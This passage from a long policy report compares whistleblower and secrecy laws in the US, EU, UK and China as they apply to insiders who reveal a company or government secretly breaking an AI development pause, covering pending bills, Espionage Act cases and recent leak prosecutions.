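They would only need to reasonably believe that what they reported met one of these descriptions. They could tell a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, their supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. The bill does not cover reports to journalists, outside safety groups or a treaty's inspectors.

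The bill defines an employer as almost any business that pays someone for work, whether or not it develops AI. An electrical firm therefore couldn't lawfully punish an electrician for reporting a hidden data centre, nor could a chip supplier punish a clerk for doing so. SB 53 protects neither worker. Under the bill, the AI developer could still retaliate by dropping the supplier, because the bill restricts only how an employer treats the people it pays. Outside evaluators have a similar problem, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) warns that the bill could leave them unprotected.

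Much would depend on how courts read "substantial and specific". In cases about government employees, they have considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. In 2010 a federal appeals court accepted a warning by Teresa Chambers, the former chief of the US Park Police, that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway with too few officers on patrol. That is a much lower threshold than SB 53's 50 deaths or serious injuries. But Chambers could point to accidents that had already happened. An engineer who knew only that her company was secretly training a larger model might struggle to say what harm it would do, or when.

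Breaking a voluntary pause would therefore not be enough by itself. The engineer would have a strong case if the company had paused because its tests revealed a specific danger, since resuming the work would look like a failure to respond to that danger. Her case would be weaker if the pause had been a general precaution.

The bill also protects only a "lawful act", so it might not protect an employee who hands over training logs. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies to reports of suspected violations of law. If the danger she reported broke no law, the company could argue that giving its secrets to an official was unlawful and that the bill therefore did not protect her. A court might reject this argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but the text leaves this unsettled.

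### Remedies and forced arbitration

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill borrows its burden of proof from aviation law, and it is essentially the same as under SB 53. The aviation procedure normally allows only 90 days to file the first complaint, so she could lose her claim by waiting longer.

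If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. If she earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for one year, she would receive $800,000 before interest and other damages. The engineer in the earlier example also lost $3 million in unvested shares, which the bill does not mention. A court would have to decide whether to treat them as pay and double them, treat them as ordinary damages, or leave them out.

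No contract or company policy, including exit papers like OpenAI's, could waive these rights, and an employer could not force her into private arbitration before she sought relief. But the bill sets no fine for a company that uses such papers and offers no reward for information. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) judge that the bill already meets most of the requirements for a strong law, but they include penalties among the five areas they want Congress to amend.

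### Where the bill stands

Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. According to the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley, 22 organisations endorsed it later that year, arguing that insiders' disclosures had often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". But the bill stalled, and in June 2026 Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed both it and its House companion as only introduced.

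Grassley and Senator Chris Coons then tried to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that they submitted their amendment on 24 June and that the Senate ordered it to "lie on the table". That order allowed senators to call it up later and was not a vote for or against it. As of early December 2026, neither version appeared to have become law.

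### The Great American AI Act

*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft in the House of Representatives, copies most of the procedures and remedies in Grassley's bill but narrows what people may report. Its definition of an AI violation covers only breaches of federal law and omits Grassley's separate category for dangers. Representative Jay Obernolte, one of its two main authors, had also sponsored the House companion to Grassley's bill.

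The draft may restore the danger standard through a cross-reference. It also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under the provisions for federal employees, which cover substantial and specific dangers. A court could conclude that private staff may report the same dangers, or that Congress meant only to preserve rights that federal employees already had. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte supports the narrower reading because it mentions only reports that a company has violated federal AI law.

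Even on that reading, the draft could help enforce a pause. Like SB 53, it would require large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a developer that broke a pause written into its framework would violate federal law. Contractors, as well as employees, could report the breach. The maximum fine would be $1 million a day, whereas California's is $1 million per violation. For a secret run lasting 180 days, the maximum would be $180 million. Under Parshall's inspection rule, a company that valued the model at $1 billion would then be deterred only if it expected at least about an 85% chance of discovery, compared with more than 99.9% under SB 53.

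The framework duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The whistleblower section has no expiry date, but if those duties expired, there would be much less federal AI law whose violation employees could report.

### Would federal law displace California's?

The same draft would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, also for three years. This pre-emption would probably suspend SB 53's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks, at least as it applies to development.

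California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, would remain in force because the draft exempts laws of general application. Employees could use it to report breaches of the new federal framework duty, since it also covers violations of federal law. It is less clear whether SB 53's protections for safety staff would remain in force. They apply only to frontier developers, which suggests that they regulate AI development specifically. But they govern how a company treats its employees, not how it builds a model, so a court could decide that they still apply.

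If those protections fell, California's safety staff would lose their anonymous internal channel and their clearest right to report a catastrophic danger when no law had been broken. Whether they gained a federal right to replace it would depend on the disputed cross-reference. Passing Grassley's bill alongside the draft would largely make up for these losses, but would not restore the anonymous channel. Grassley's bill alone contains no pre-emption clause and would add to California's protections.

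The draft has not become law. Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin introduced a separate bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that this bill would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports. Insiders could be worse off if Congress displaced state protections without adding equally strong federal ones.

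### New York and Illinois

New York already protects workers in every industry who warn about dangers, even if the dangers break no law. Section 740 of its Labor Law, whose expanded version took effect in January 2022, covers employees, former employees and individual contractors. They may report anything they reasonably believe violates a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can tell a supervisor or a public body, including a legislator, a regulator or the police.

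Before going to a public body, an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to notify her employer. If the executives had ordered the breach, this would give them time to hide it. The law makes exceptions if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that a warning would lead someone to destroy evidence or that her supervisor already knows and will not act. An engineer who found a secret training run could probably use one of these exceptions, although a court might later disagree.

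New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, does not appear to contain whistleblower protections. It will still help whistleblowers when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, because it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. A company that broke a commitment to pause in its framework could be violating state law, and section 740 would protect an employee who reported it.

Illinois has a rule similar to New York's, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegal acts. Since January 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety. They can therefore report a dangerous breach of a pause without relying on SB 315, the state's new frontier AI law, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and will add duties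 whose violation they can report.

These laws mainly protect people who work in the state that passed them. An engineer in San Francisco could not normally rely on New York's law just because her company had an office in Manhattan.

### The European Union

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers far more kinds of people. It requires member states to protect employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants and workers at suppliers or subcontractors, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for a whistleblower's report. A company can't use a contract to remove these rights. If a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another, justified reason.

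From 2 August 2026, the AI Act extended this protection to reports that a company has broken the EU's AI rules. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, had opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports and lets officials send follow-up questions. For the roughly eight months in between, insiders who used the channel could count on the directive's protection only if their report also concerned an area the directive already covered, such as product safety or personal data.

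The directive can also protect people who go to the press if they have already reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They may go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities might collude with the company or let evidence disappear. No American law described here so clearly protects private-sector staff who go to the press.

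However, the directive protects reports about breaches of EU law, and breaking a voluntary pause is not automatically a breach. A secret training run could be a breach if the company failed to notify the Commission. A developer that intends to sell a model in the EU must do so within two weeks of learning that the model's training will exceed 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. But the AI Act generally does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market, so a company that planned to keep the model in-house could argue that it did not have to notify the Commission.

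An engineer in California can send evidence to the AI Office, but the directive, as European employment law, probably would not protect her job. The directive also leaves member states' rules on classified information in place, so it would do little for someone working on a secret government project.

### The United Kingdom

British law is unusually useful to someone reporting that a company broke an agreement to pause AI development. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that they are acting in the public interest and that someone has failed to comply with "any legal obligation". The Employment Appeal Tribunal held in 2001 that this includes obligations under a contract. If Google DeepMind had signed a binding agreement with its rivals to pause, the Act could protect a researcher in London who reported a breach, even if the breach violated no statute.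 An informal promise would not count as a legal obligation, but the Act could still protect her if she reported a danger to anyone's health or safety.

The act covers agency staff and some contractors, but usually not people who are genuinely self-employed. Workers can report to their employer, a lawyer or an official body on an approved list. They can go to the press only under stricter conditions, for example if they have already told their employer or reasonably fear that it would destroy the evidence. The act also cancels any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure.

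### The laws compared

| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom | Would breaking a voluntary pause count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Shareholder fraud, some other frauds, breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, managers | Only if the company also committed such a fraud or breach, for example by misleading investors |
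| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US, not enacted) | Employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Only if it involved one of these |
| Great American AI Act (US, draft) | Employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI; possibly dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Yes, if the pause was in the company's published framework |
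| SB 53 and section 1102.5 (California) | Employees, with extra rights for covered employees | Violations of law; for covered employees, catastrophic dangers too | Government agencies and managers; for dangers, the Attorney General, federal authorities and managers | Yes, if it was in the published framework; otherwise mainly if a covered employee reported a catastrophic danger |
| Labor Law section 740 (New York) | Employees and individual contractors | Violations of law, substantial and specific dangers | Public bodies, supervisors | If it created such a danger; from 2027, probably also if the pause was in the published framework |
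| Whistleblower Act (Illinois) | Employees | Violations of law, substantial and specific dangers | Government agencies, managers | If it created such a danger or broke a law |
| Whistleblower Directive and AI Act (EU) | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, job applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act and some other EU laws | The company, national authorities, the AI Office; the public under conditions | Only if it also broke one of those laws |
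| Public Interest Disclosure Act (UK) | Employees, agency staff and some contractors | Breaches of legal obligations, including contracts; dangers to health or safety | The employer, lawyers, approved official bodies; the press under stricter conditions | Yes, if the pause was a binding contract; otherwise if it endangered someone or broke a law |

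## What happens to people who disclose secret US government programs?

The laws that protect company employees do little for someone who exposes a classified US government program. An official who told a journalist or a foreign inspector that her government had secretly broken a pause would probably be committing a serious crime, even if what she said were true. She could lawfully tell an inspector general or certain members of Congress, but they would be unlikely to tell the other countries keeping to the pause.

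### How a program becomes secret

Information normally becomes classified when an authorised official decides to classify it. Under President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526, the government must own or control the information, and it must fall into a listed category, such as military plans or scientific matters related to national security. The official must also conclude that its release could be expected to damage national security. Information is "top secret" if the expected damage is exceptionally grave, "secret" if it is serious and "confidential" if it is anything less. Information about a covert AI training run for the Pentagon would easily meet the requirements for classification.

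The order forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment. But officials who had broken a pause could say they classified the information to protect a military capability. An employee who disagreed could challenge the classification internally but could not release the information herself.

A person can see classified information only if she has a security clearance, which requires a background investigation, and needs to know the particular facts. She must also sign a non-disclosure agreement, usually Standard Form 312, which binds her for life unless the government releases her in writing. The agreement entitles the government to any money she makes from an unauthorised disclosure, but it preserves her right to report wrongdoing through lawful channels. Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, has a form for staff giving up their access that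 lists both the espionage statutes and laws protecting whistleblowers.

Special access programs restrict knowledge further. Each has its own list of approved people, and a top-secret clearance does not put anyone on it. The Defense Department keeps even the existence of some of these programs secret and may use cover stories to do so. For the most sensitive programs, the Secretary of Defense can waive the normal report to Congress and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. If a covert AI project had this status, a technician might think she was maintaining a weather-forecasting cluster, and most members of Congress would not be told about the project.

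### Nuclear information is secret from the start

Nuclear weapons information is legally secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it. Lawyers call it "born secret". The Atomic Energy Act covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and about the production of their key materials, unless the government has specifically released it. The government reads the Act as barring even a physicist without a clearance from publishing a bomb design worked out at home. Disclosing such data with intent to help a foreign nation can bring life imprisonment.

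In 1979, the government used this rule to persuade a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had no clearance and relied on interviews and unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment it is created, but no such law covers AI research. An official generally cannot classify a company's new training method unless the government owns or controls it, so a company insider who reveals a forbidden training run normally exposes a trade secret, not a state secret. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, and company insiders could then face prison too.

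### The Espionage Act

Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917, decades before the modern classification system. Its main provision on leaks, section 793, protects information "relating to the national defense" whether or not anyone has classified it. Courts read this phrase broadly, although they require that the government has kept the information closely held. Under the U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, prosecutors in a typical leak case must prove that the defendant:

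- had a document or other information relating to the national defence;
- wilfully passed it to someone not entitled to receive it;
- had reason to believe that it could be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, if she passed on information and not a document.

The maximum sentence is ten years for each count. The section also punishes people who wilfully keep such material without permission, even if they show it to nobody.

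Prosecutors could easily prove the last element against someone who disclosed evidence that the United States was secretly training a model forbidden by an AI pause. The evidence would help China decide how to respond, so the disclosure would be to a foreign nation's advantage, even if the insider believed it would also make Americans safer.

Section 798 is narrower, covering classified information about codes and the interception of communications. Prosecutors do not have to show that a disclosure could cause harm, and the maximum sentence is again ten years. They might use this section against someone who revealed that the NSA was training a forbidden model to analyse intercepted messages. The section exempts information given to a congressional committee "upon lawful demand", but this exemption does not clearly protect an employee who volunteers information.

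Telling a foreign government is much more dangerous than telling a newspaper. Section 794 allows life imprisonment for anyone who gives a foreign government defence information with reason to believe it will help that country. It also allows the death penalty in some cases, including disclosures that directly concern a "major element of defense strategy". A prosecutor could argue that a decisive military AI project fits that description. The Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* associates section 794 with "classic spying", but the statute makes no exception for someone who reports a treaty violation to the other party.

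In one case, John Murray Rowe Jr. received 126 months in prison for attempting to deliver defence information to a foreign government and for three related offences, according to the Justice Department's *Former Defense Contractor Sentenced to Over 10 Years in Prison*. Rowe was not a whistleblower. However, an engineer who sent training logs to Chinese inspectors could face the same charge.

### Why good motives are no defence

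Neither section 793 nor section 798 provides a public-interest defence. To act wilfully, a defendant has to know that her conduct is unlawful, but she does not have to want to harm her country. Courts have therefore usually treated her motives and any public benefit from the disclosure as irrelevant to her guilt.

The leading case concerned Samuel Morison, a Navy analyst who sent a British magazine classified satellite photographs of a Soviet shipyard in 1984. He argued that Congress had aimed the Espionage Act at spies, not at people who talk to the press. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 1988 because it found no such exception in the text, and held that the First Amendment did not protect him.

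Judges have also been reluctant to create an exception. They tend to see the balance between secrecy and publicity as a matter for Congress, and they doubt their ability to predict what harm a disclosure will do. The general defence of necessity, which can excuse a crime that prevents a greater harm, fails if the defendant had a lawful alternative, and the government can argue that she could have gone to an inspector general or to Congress. The Supreme Court has not directly decided whether the Constitution requires a public-interest defence. A judge can still pass a shorter sentence if the defendant had good motives.

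### The lawful route to Congress

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies send classified complaints to Congress. A complaint must raise an "urgent concern", which means one of the following:

- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or violation of law in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity;
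- a false statement to Congress, or a deliberate withholding of information from it, about an important fact concerning such an activity;
- a reprisal against someone for reporting an urgent concern.

Differences of opinion about public policy do not count.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* describes how the process begins. In outline, it has four steps:

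1. The employee takes her complaint to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing from inside the executive branch.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may approach the committees herself. She must first notify the head of the agency and follow instructions on how to contact the committees securely.

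The agency's leaders therefore normally learn of a complaint before Congress does. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine that an inspector general had found credible. The Justice Department had advised that the complaint was not an urgent concern because it did not involve an intelligence activity. Congress partly addressed this problem in the intelligence authorisation act for 2022, which gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*.

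Inspectors general are vulnerable because the president can dismiss them. In 2020 Trump removed Michael Atkinson, who had handled the Ukraine whistleblower complaint. In January 2025 he dismissed about 17 others, including those at the Defense and Energy Departments, where a secret AI project might well be based. That September, a federal judge ruled the 2025 dismissals unlawful because Trump had not given Congress the required notice, but she did not reinstate them.

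Complaints can also take much longer to reach Congress than the official timetable suggests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that a highly classified complaint against the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had still not reached Congress about eight months after an official filed it. Her office called the allegations baseless. A few senior lawmakers saw a redacted version of the complaint soon after the article appeared.

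### Reprisal through clearances

An agency can end an intelligence officer's career by suspending her security clearance, which she needs to do the job. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board hearing federal employees' appeals may not review the merits of such decisions. In 2012, Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19, which forbade agencies from using clearance decisions to punish lawful whistleblowing, and Congress later passed similar protections.

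An employee who believes her agency has punished her for a lawful report can ask its inspector general to investigate. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, if that fails, she can request an external review by the intelligence community's inspector general. But the POGO fact sheet *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, from a group that monitors the federal government, calls these protections "toothless" because inspectors general cannot force an agency to remedy the retaliation. An employee could win her review and still depend on the agency that punished her to restore her clearance. In contrast, SB 53 lets a company engineer sue her employer.

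### Could this route expose a broken pause?

Whether breaking a pause would count as an urgent concern depends partly on the commitment's legal form. If the Senate had approved a treaty and Congress had written its limits into law, an NSA employee could report a forbidden training run as a violation of law. If the president had only promised restraint to other leaders, the employee would have to call the breach a serious abuse, and the inspector general could treat the complaint as a disagreement about policy. The employee would have a stronger case if officials had lied to the intelligence committees about the project, because such a lie would be an urgent concern whatever the commitment's legal status.

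The project would also have to be an intelligence activity. A model that the NSA trained to analyse intercepted messages should qualify, but one built at a nuclear weapons laboratory or an ordinary military research office might not. Employees there could still approach their department's inspector general under other laws. In either case, government lawyers might already have written a secret opinion that the project complied with the pause. An inspector general could then find that the employee had reported in good faith but was mistaken.

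The committees' leaders might also already know about the project and approve of it, in which case the employee would be reporting it to people who want it to continue. Her complaint would help most if the executive had kept the project from the leaders, or if some members opposed it but lacked the details.

Even a successful complaint would probably not reach the foreign governments that had agreed to the pause. The intelligence committees hear classified complaints in private, and their members may not disclose them on their own. The Senate committee can vote to publish classified information, but if the president objects, the full Senate has to decide. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings, and Senator Mike Gravel relied on this in 1971 when he read parts of the secret Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record. A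 senator could reveal a violation of the pause in the same way, but her colleagues could remove her from the committee or expel her from the Senate.

Congress could quietly end the breach by cutting off the money, which would benefit the other parties even if they never heard of it. But the other parties could not rely on a process they cannot observe. Quiet action by Congress would also do little to deter cheating under Parshall's inspection rule, because a state loses nothing abroad when only its own legislators discover the breach.

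### Four people who disclosed secrets

The best-known leak cases of recent decades had very different outcomes:

| Person | What they disclosed | Charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Drake, senior NSA executive | Information about waste and mismanagement at the NSA, to *The Baltimore Sun* | Ten, including five under section 793 for keeping documents; up to 35 years | Pleaded guilty to a minor computer offence; one year's probation and 240 hours of community service |
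| Chelsea Manning, Army intelligence analyst | About 700,000 military and diplomatic documents, to the website WikiLeaks | 22, including aiding the enemy | 35 years; released after seven |
| Edward Snowden, NSA contractor | Many documents about mass surveillance, to journalists | Theft and violations of sections 793 and 798; up to 30 years | Left the country before prosecutors charged him; Russia made him a citizen in 2022 |
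| Reality Winner, NSA contractor | One report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems, to *The Intercept* | One under section 793 | Pleaded guilty; 63 months |

Drake raised concerns about NSA programs with his superiors, congressional investigators and the Defense Department's inspector general before he contacted the newspaper. The FBI searched his home in 2007, and prosecutors charged him in 2010 with illegally keeping classified documents, not with leaking them. Their case collapsed days before the trial in 2011, and the judge criticised the government for leaving Drake in uncertainty for so long. By then Drake had lost his career and spent much of his savings, so even a failed prosecution can frighten colleagues.

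Manning said she wanted to start a public debate about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The military judge acquitted her of aiding the enemy but convicted her of 20 offences, six of them under the Espionage Act. Obama shortened her sentence in January 2017, and she left prison that May. She disclosed far more than an insider would need to in order to expose one AI project, although documents about such a project might also contain technical secrets.

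Snowden revealed, among other things, that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised the collection, and Congress replaced the program that year. The charges against him remained, because disclosing an unlawful program can still be a crime. He has said he would return to the US for trial if he could argue that his disclosures served the public.

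Winner's case shows how quickly investigators can find the source of a leak. *The Intercept* showed the government a copy of her document, and creases in it suggested that someone had printed it. NSA records showed that only six people had printed it, and one of them, Winner, had emailed the publication from her work computer. In 2018 she received what prosecutors described as the longest federal sentence for a leak to the media. If only 20 people knew about a secret AI project, investigators would start with a list of suspects almost as short as in Winner's case, before checking any logs.

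### Taking an author's earnings

The government can also punish people who reveal no secrets. Frank Snepp, a CIA officer in Saigon until the city fell in 1975, published a highly critical book about the evacuation two years later. He had promised in writing to publish nothing about the agency without its approval, but he did not submit the manuscript. The government sued him and conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the book contained no classified information.

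In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Snepp had violated a position of trust, and it awarded the government all his earnings from his book. The majority reasoned that foreign intelligence services and informants would trust the CIA less if former officers could decide for themselves what was safe to publish. The dissenters objected that his CIA contract existed to protect secrets and that he had revealed none.

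The government used the same rule against Snowden over his memoir and won a judgment of more than $5 million in 2020. A retired official who had signed a similar agreement could therefore lose the proceeds of a book about a broken pause, even if it contained only unclassified facts. This resembles OpenAI's former threat to take back employees' equity, but the Supreme Court has approved the government's remedy.

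### Prosecutions and searches in 2026

Leak investigations intensified in 2026. In January the FBI arrested Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor with a top-secret clearance. The Associated Press' *Pentagon contractor indicted in leak case* (2026) reported that he was charged with five counts of unlawfully transmitting defence information to a journalist and one of retaining it. Each count carries up to ten years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland man indicted*, so he faced up to 60 years, though actual sentences are usually far shorter.

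Six days after the arrest, agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, the *Washington Post* reporter who had allegedly received the information. They took two laptops, a phone, a portable drive, a recorder and an exercise watch. Natanson had over 1,200 confidential sources in more than 120 agencies and offices, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). This suggests that many federal employees will talk to a reporter they trust, although most of her sources may have revealed nothing classified.

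The judge who approved the search had rejected several broader versions of the warrant. He later found that prosecutors had failed to mention a law that restricts searches for journalists' materials. He decided that the court would examine the devices itself rather than leave this to a government team, and a second judge upheld his decision in May. The warrant covered perhaps a handful of documents, and the devices held more than a thousand irrelevant to the case.

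The Justice Department had made such searches easier when Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew a Biden-era policy against using subpoenas and warrants to obtain journalists' information (Free Speech Center, *Washington Post reporter and limits of governmental search of electronic devices*). In February 2026 the department subpoenaed testimony and notes from Matthew Cole, a freelance reporter who had helped report a story about a failed Navy SEAL mission in North Korea (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *Freelance reporter subpoenaed for testimony, notes in leak investigation*, 2026). Cole is fighting the subpoena.

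In November, a federal appeals court unanimously blocked an order for LinkedIn to hand over data about a group of journalists (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak investigation*, 2026). This separate case may concern the same story. The judges feared that the order would expose unrelated confidential sources. They told the lower court to narrow it, so prosecutors may still get some of the data.

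These rulings mainly help sources whom the government can't find in any other way. The FBI had identified Perez-Lugones before it searched Natanson's home. It had found five occasions when he opened classified information that later appeared in her articles. A secret AI project would probably keep similar access records, and a ruling that protected a journalist's phone would not stop investigators from reading them.

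Other prosecutions followed that year. In April prosecutors charged Courtney Williams, an Army veteran, with leaking classified material to a journalist. In October the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a CIA contractor whom it accuses of repeatedly opening intelligence reports he did not need for his work and sharing information with a reporter, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026).

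Prosecutors also charged James Comey, the former FBI director and a critic of Trump, over an alleged leak to *The New York Times* in October 2016. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026), his lawyers say he is innocent and that two earlier investigations ended without charges. In *DOJ’s Third Effort to Get Comey Is Another Loser*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith (2026) argues that the case came too late, because the law requires a grand jury indictment within ten years and prosecutors never obtained one. Even with that limit, an insider who exposed a secret AI project could fear prosecution for a decade.

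### Is the secrecy justified?

Defenders of secrecy argue that disclosures can get people killed and destroy sources of intelligence that took years to build. They also point out that a government cannot take back technical knowledge once it is public. This argument is particularly strong for AI, because rivals might learn how to train a better model from the same documents that prove a breach. A disclosure intended to enforce a pause in AI development could then speed that development up.

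Another argument for secrecy is that voters elect the president and Congress to decide which programs the country needs, so an unelected analyst should not overrule them. She may also see only one compartment of a project and misjudge its purpose. For example, she might mistake a permitted test for a forbidden training run because she has not seen the exemption that covers it.

Critics reply that elected oversight works only if officials tell the overseers the truth. In March 2013 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later, Snowden's documents showed that it did. Members of the intelligence committees already knew about the phone-records program, but secrecy rules kept them from correcting Clapper in public.

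Critics also say the government punishes leaks selectively. Officials often give reporters classified information that makes their policies look good, and seldom face charges. Sentences also vary widely. John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, pleaded guilty in June 2026 to retaining classified information after sending secrets to relatives through personal accounts, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. National Security Advisor John R. Bolton, II Pleads Guilty*. Hackers allegedly linked to Iran broke into one of the accounts. Bolton agreed to a $2.25 million fine, close to the sales of his critical memoir, according to the Washington Examiner's *John Bolton pleads guilty to one count of mishandling classified information* (2026).

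On 4 December a judge sentenced Bolton to six months in prison, although prosecutors had asked for five years, as CBS News reported in *John Bolton sentenced to 6 months in prison and supervised release*. Winner's sentence for disclosing one report was more than ten times as long. Unlike Bolton, Winner meant her document to reach the public. Bolton's prosecution shows that a senior position does not guarantee immunity, though critics suspect the administration singled him out because he had turned against Trump.

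The defenders' strongest arguments concern agents' names and technical methods. They apply less well to the fact that a government has broken a pause, which an insider could reveal without explaining how the model works. But section 793 covers both kinds of disclosure, and an insider who removed every technical detail would still have no public-interest defence.

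## How do China and other states treat disclosure?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China jointly lead the coalition, so each would want to know how likely the other's insiders are to reveal a breach. Both countries threaten long prison terms, and in the worst cases death, for passing secrets abroad. But a Chinese insider has no independent court, opposition legislator or free press to turn to. Democracies also differ in how they treat disclosure, and German law exempts some secret treaty breaches from its secrecy rules.

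### What China counts as secret

China's legislature revised the State Secrets Law in February 2024, effective 1 May. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines state secrets as matters vital to national security and interests that only a limited number of people may know for a given period. They can concern defence, diplomacy, economic development, or science and technology, and the national secrecy administration can add other subjects. Ross notes in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) that the revision kept this broad definition from the original law.

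China's implementing rules for its State Secrets Law require agencies with the power to classify information to list what is secret, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024). But if investigators are unsure whether leaked information was secret, the secrecy administration decides. An engineer might therefore not learn that a fact was secret until after revealing it. Officials who wrongly classify information can be disciplined if the consequences are serious, but this does not entitle an insider to release that information.

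In China, people who handle state secrets need approval to leave the country. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) shows that the revision extended travel limits to a cooling-off period after they leave their jobs. Their duty of secrecy continues after that period ends.

The revision also added "work secrets", information that would have some adverse effect if it leaked but is not a state secret. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* says the law does not define the term clearly. A regulator's file showing that a company had misreported its training runs might qualify, even if nobody had classified it.

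### Passing secrets abroad

Under China's Criminal Law, people who supply state secrets or "intelligence" to anyone abroad face five to ten years in prison. The sentence can be shorter in minor cases, life in especially serious ones, and death if the harm is extremely grave. In 2016 state television reported that a court had sentenced Huang Yu, a technician who had worked on encryption, to death for selling about 150,000 classified documents to a foreign intelligence service.

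China's Supreme People's Court interpreted the word "intelligence" in 2001 to include unpublished matters that affect national security and interests. Prosecutors could therefore charge an insider who gave a treaty's inspectors or a foreign newspaper evidence of a secret training run, even if no official had marked it as classified.

The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law similarly widened the definition of spying. The definition had focused on state secrets and intelligence, but now also covers other documents and data related to national security. State security officers can inspect electronic devices and stop citizens who might endanger national security abroad from leaving the country.

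### Reports that China encourages

Chinese law encourages some reports. Under the Work Safety Law, anyone may report a hidden hazard or an unlawful practice to the authorities, and national rules offer rewards of up to 300,000 yuan (about $42,000) for reporting major hazards. The Ministry of State Security runs a hotline for tips about spying and can pay more than 100,000 yuan for the most valuable ones.

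These channels could help the Chinese government enforce a pause against a company that broke it without government approval. But the reports go to the government, not to foreign inspectors, so the channels would be useless if the government had ordered the breach.

Warning others through unofficial channels is risky even when the danger is real. In January 2020, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, after he warned colleagues about a new virus. The authorities withdrew the reprimand in March, after he had died of COVID-19.

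The State Secrets Law also requires any citizen who discovers that a state secret has leaked or might leak to report it promptly. If an engineer told a colleague that she planned to contact foreign inspectors, the colleague would be legally required to report her. This makes it harder for employees with doubts to find one another.

### Travel limits on AI staff

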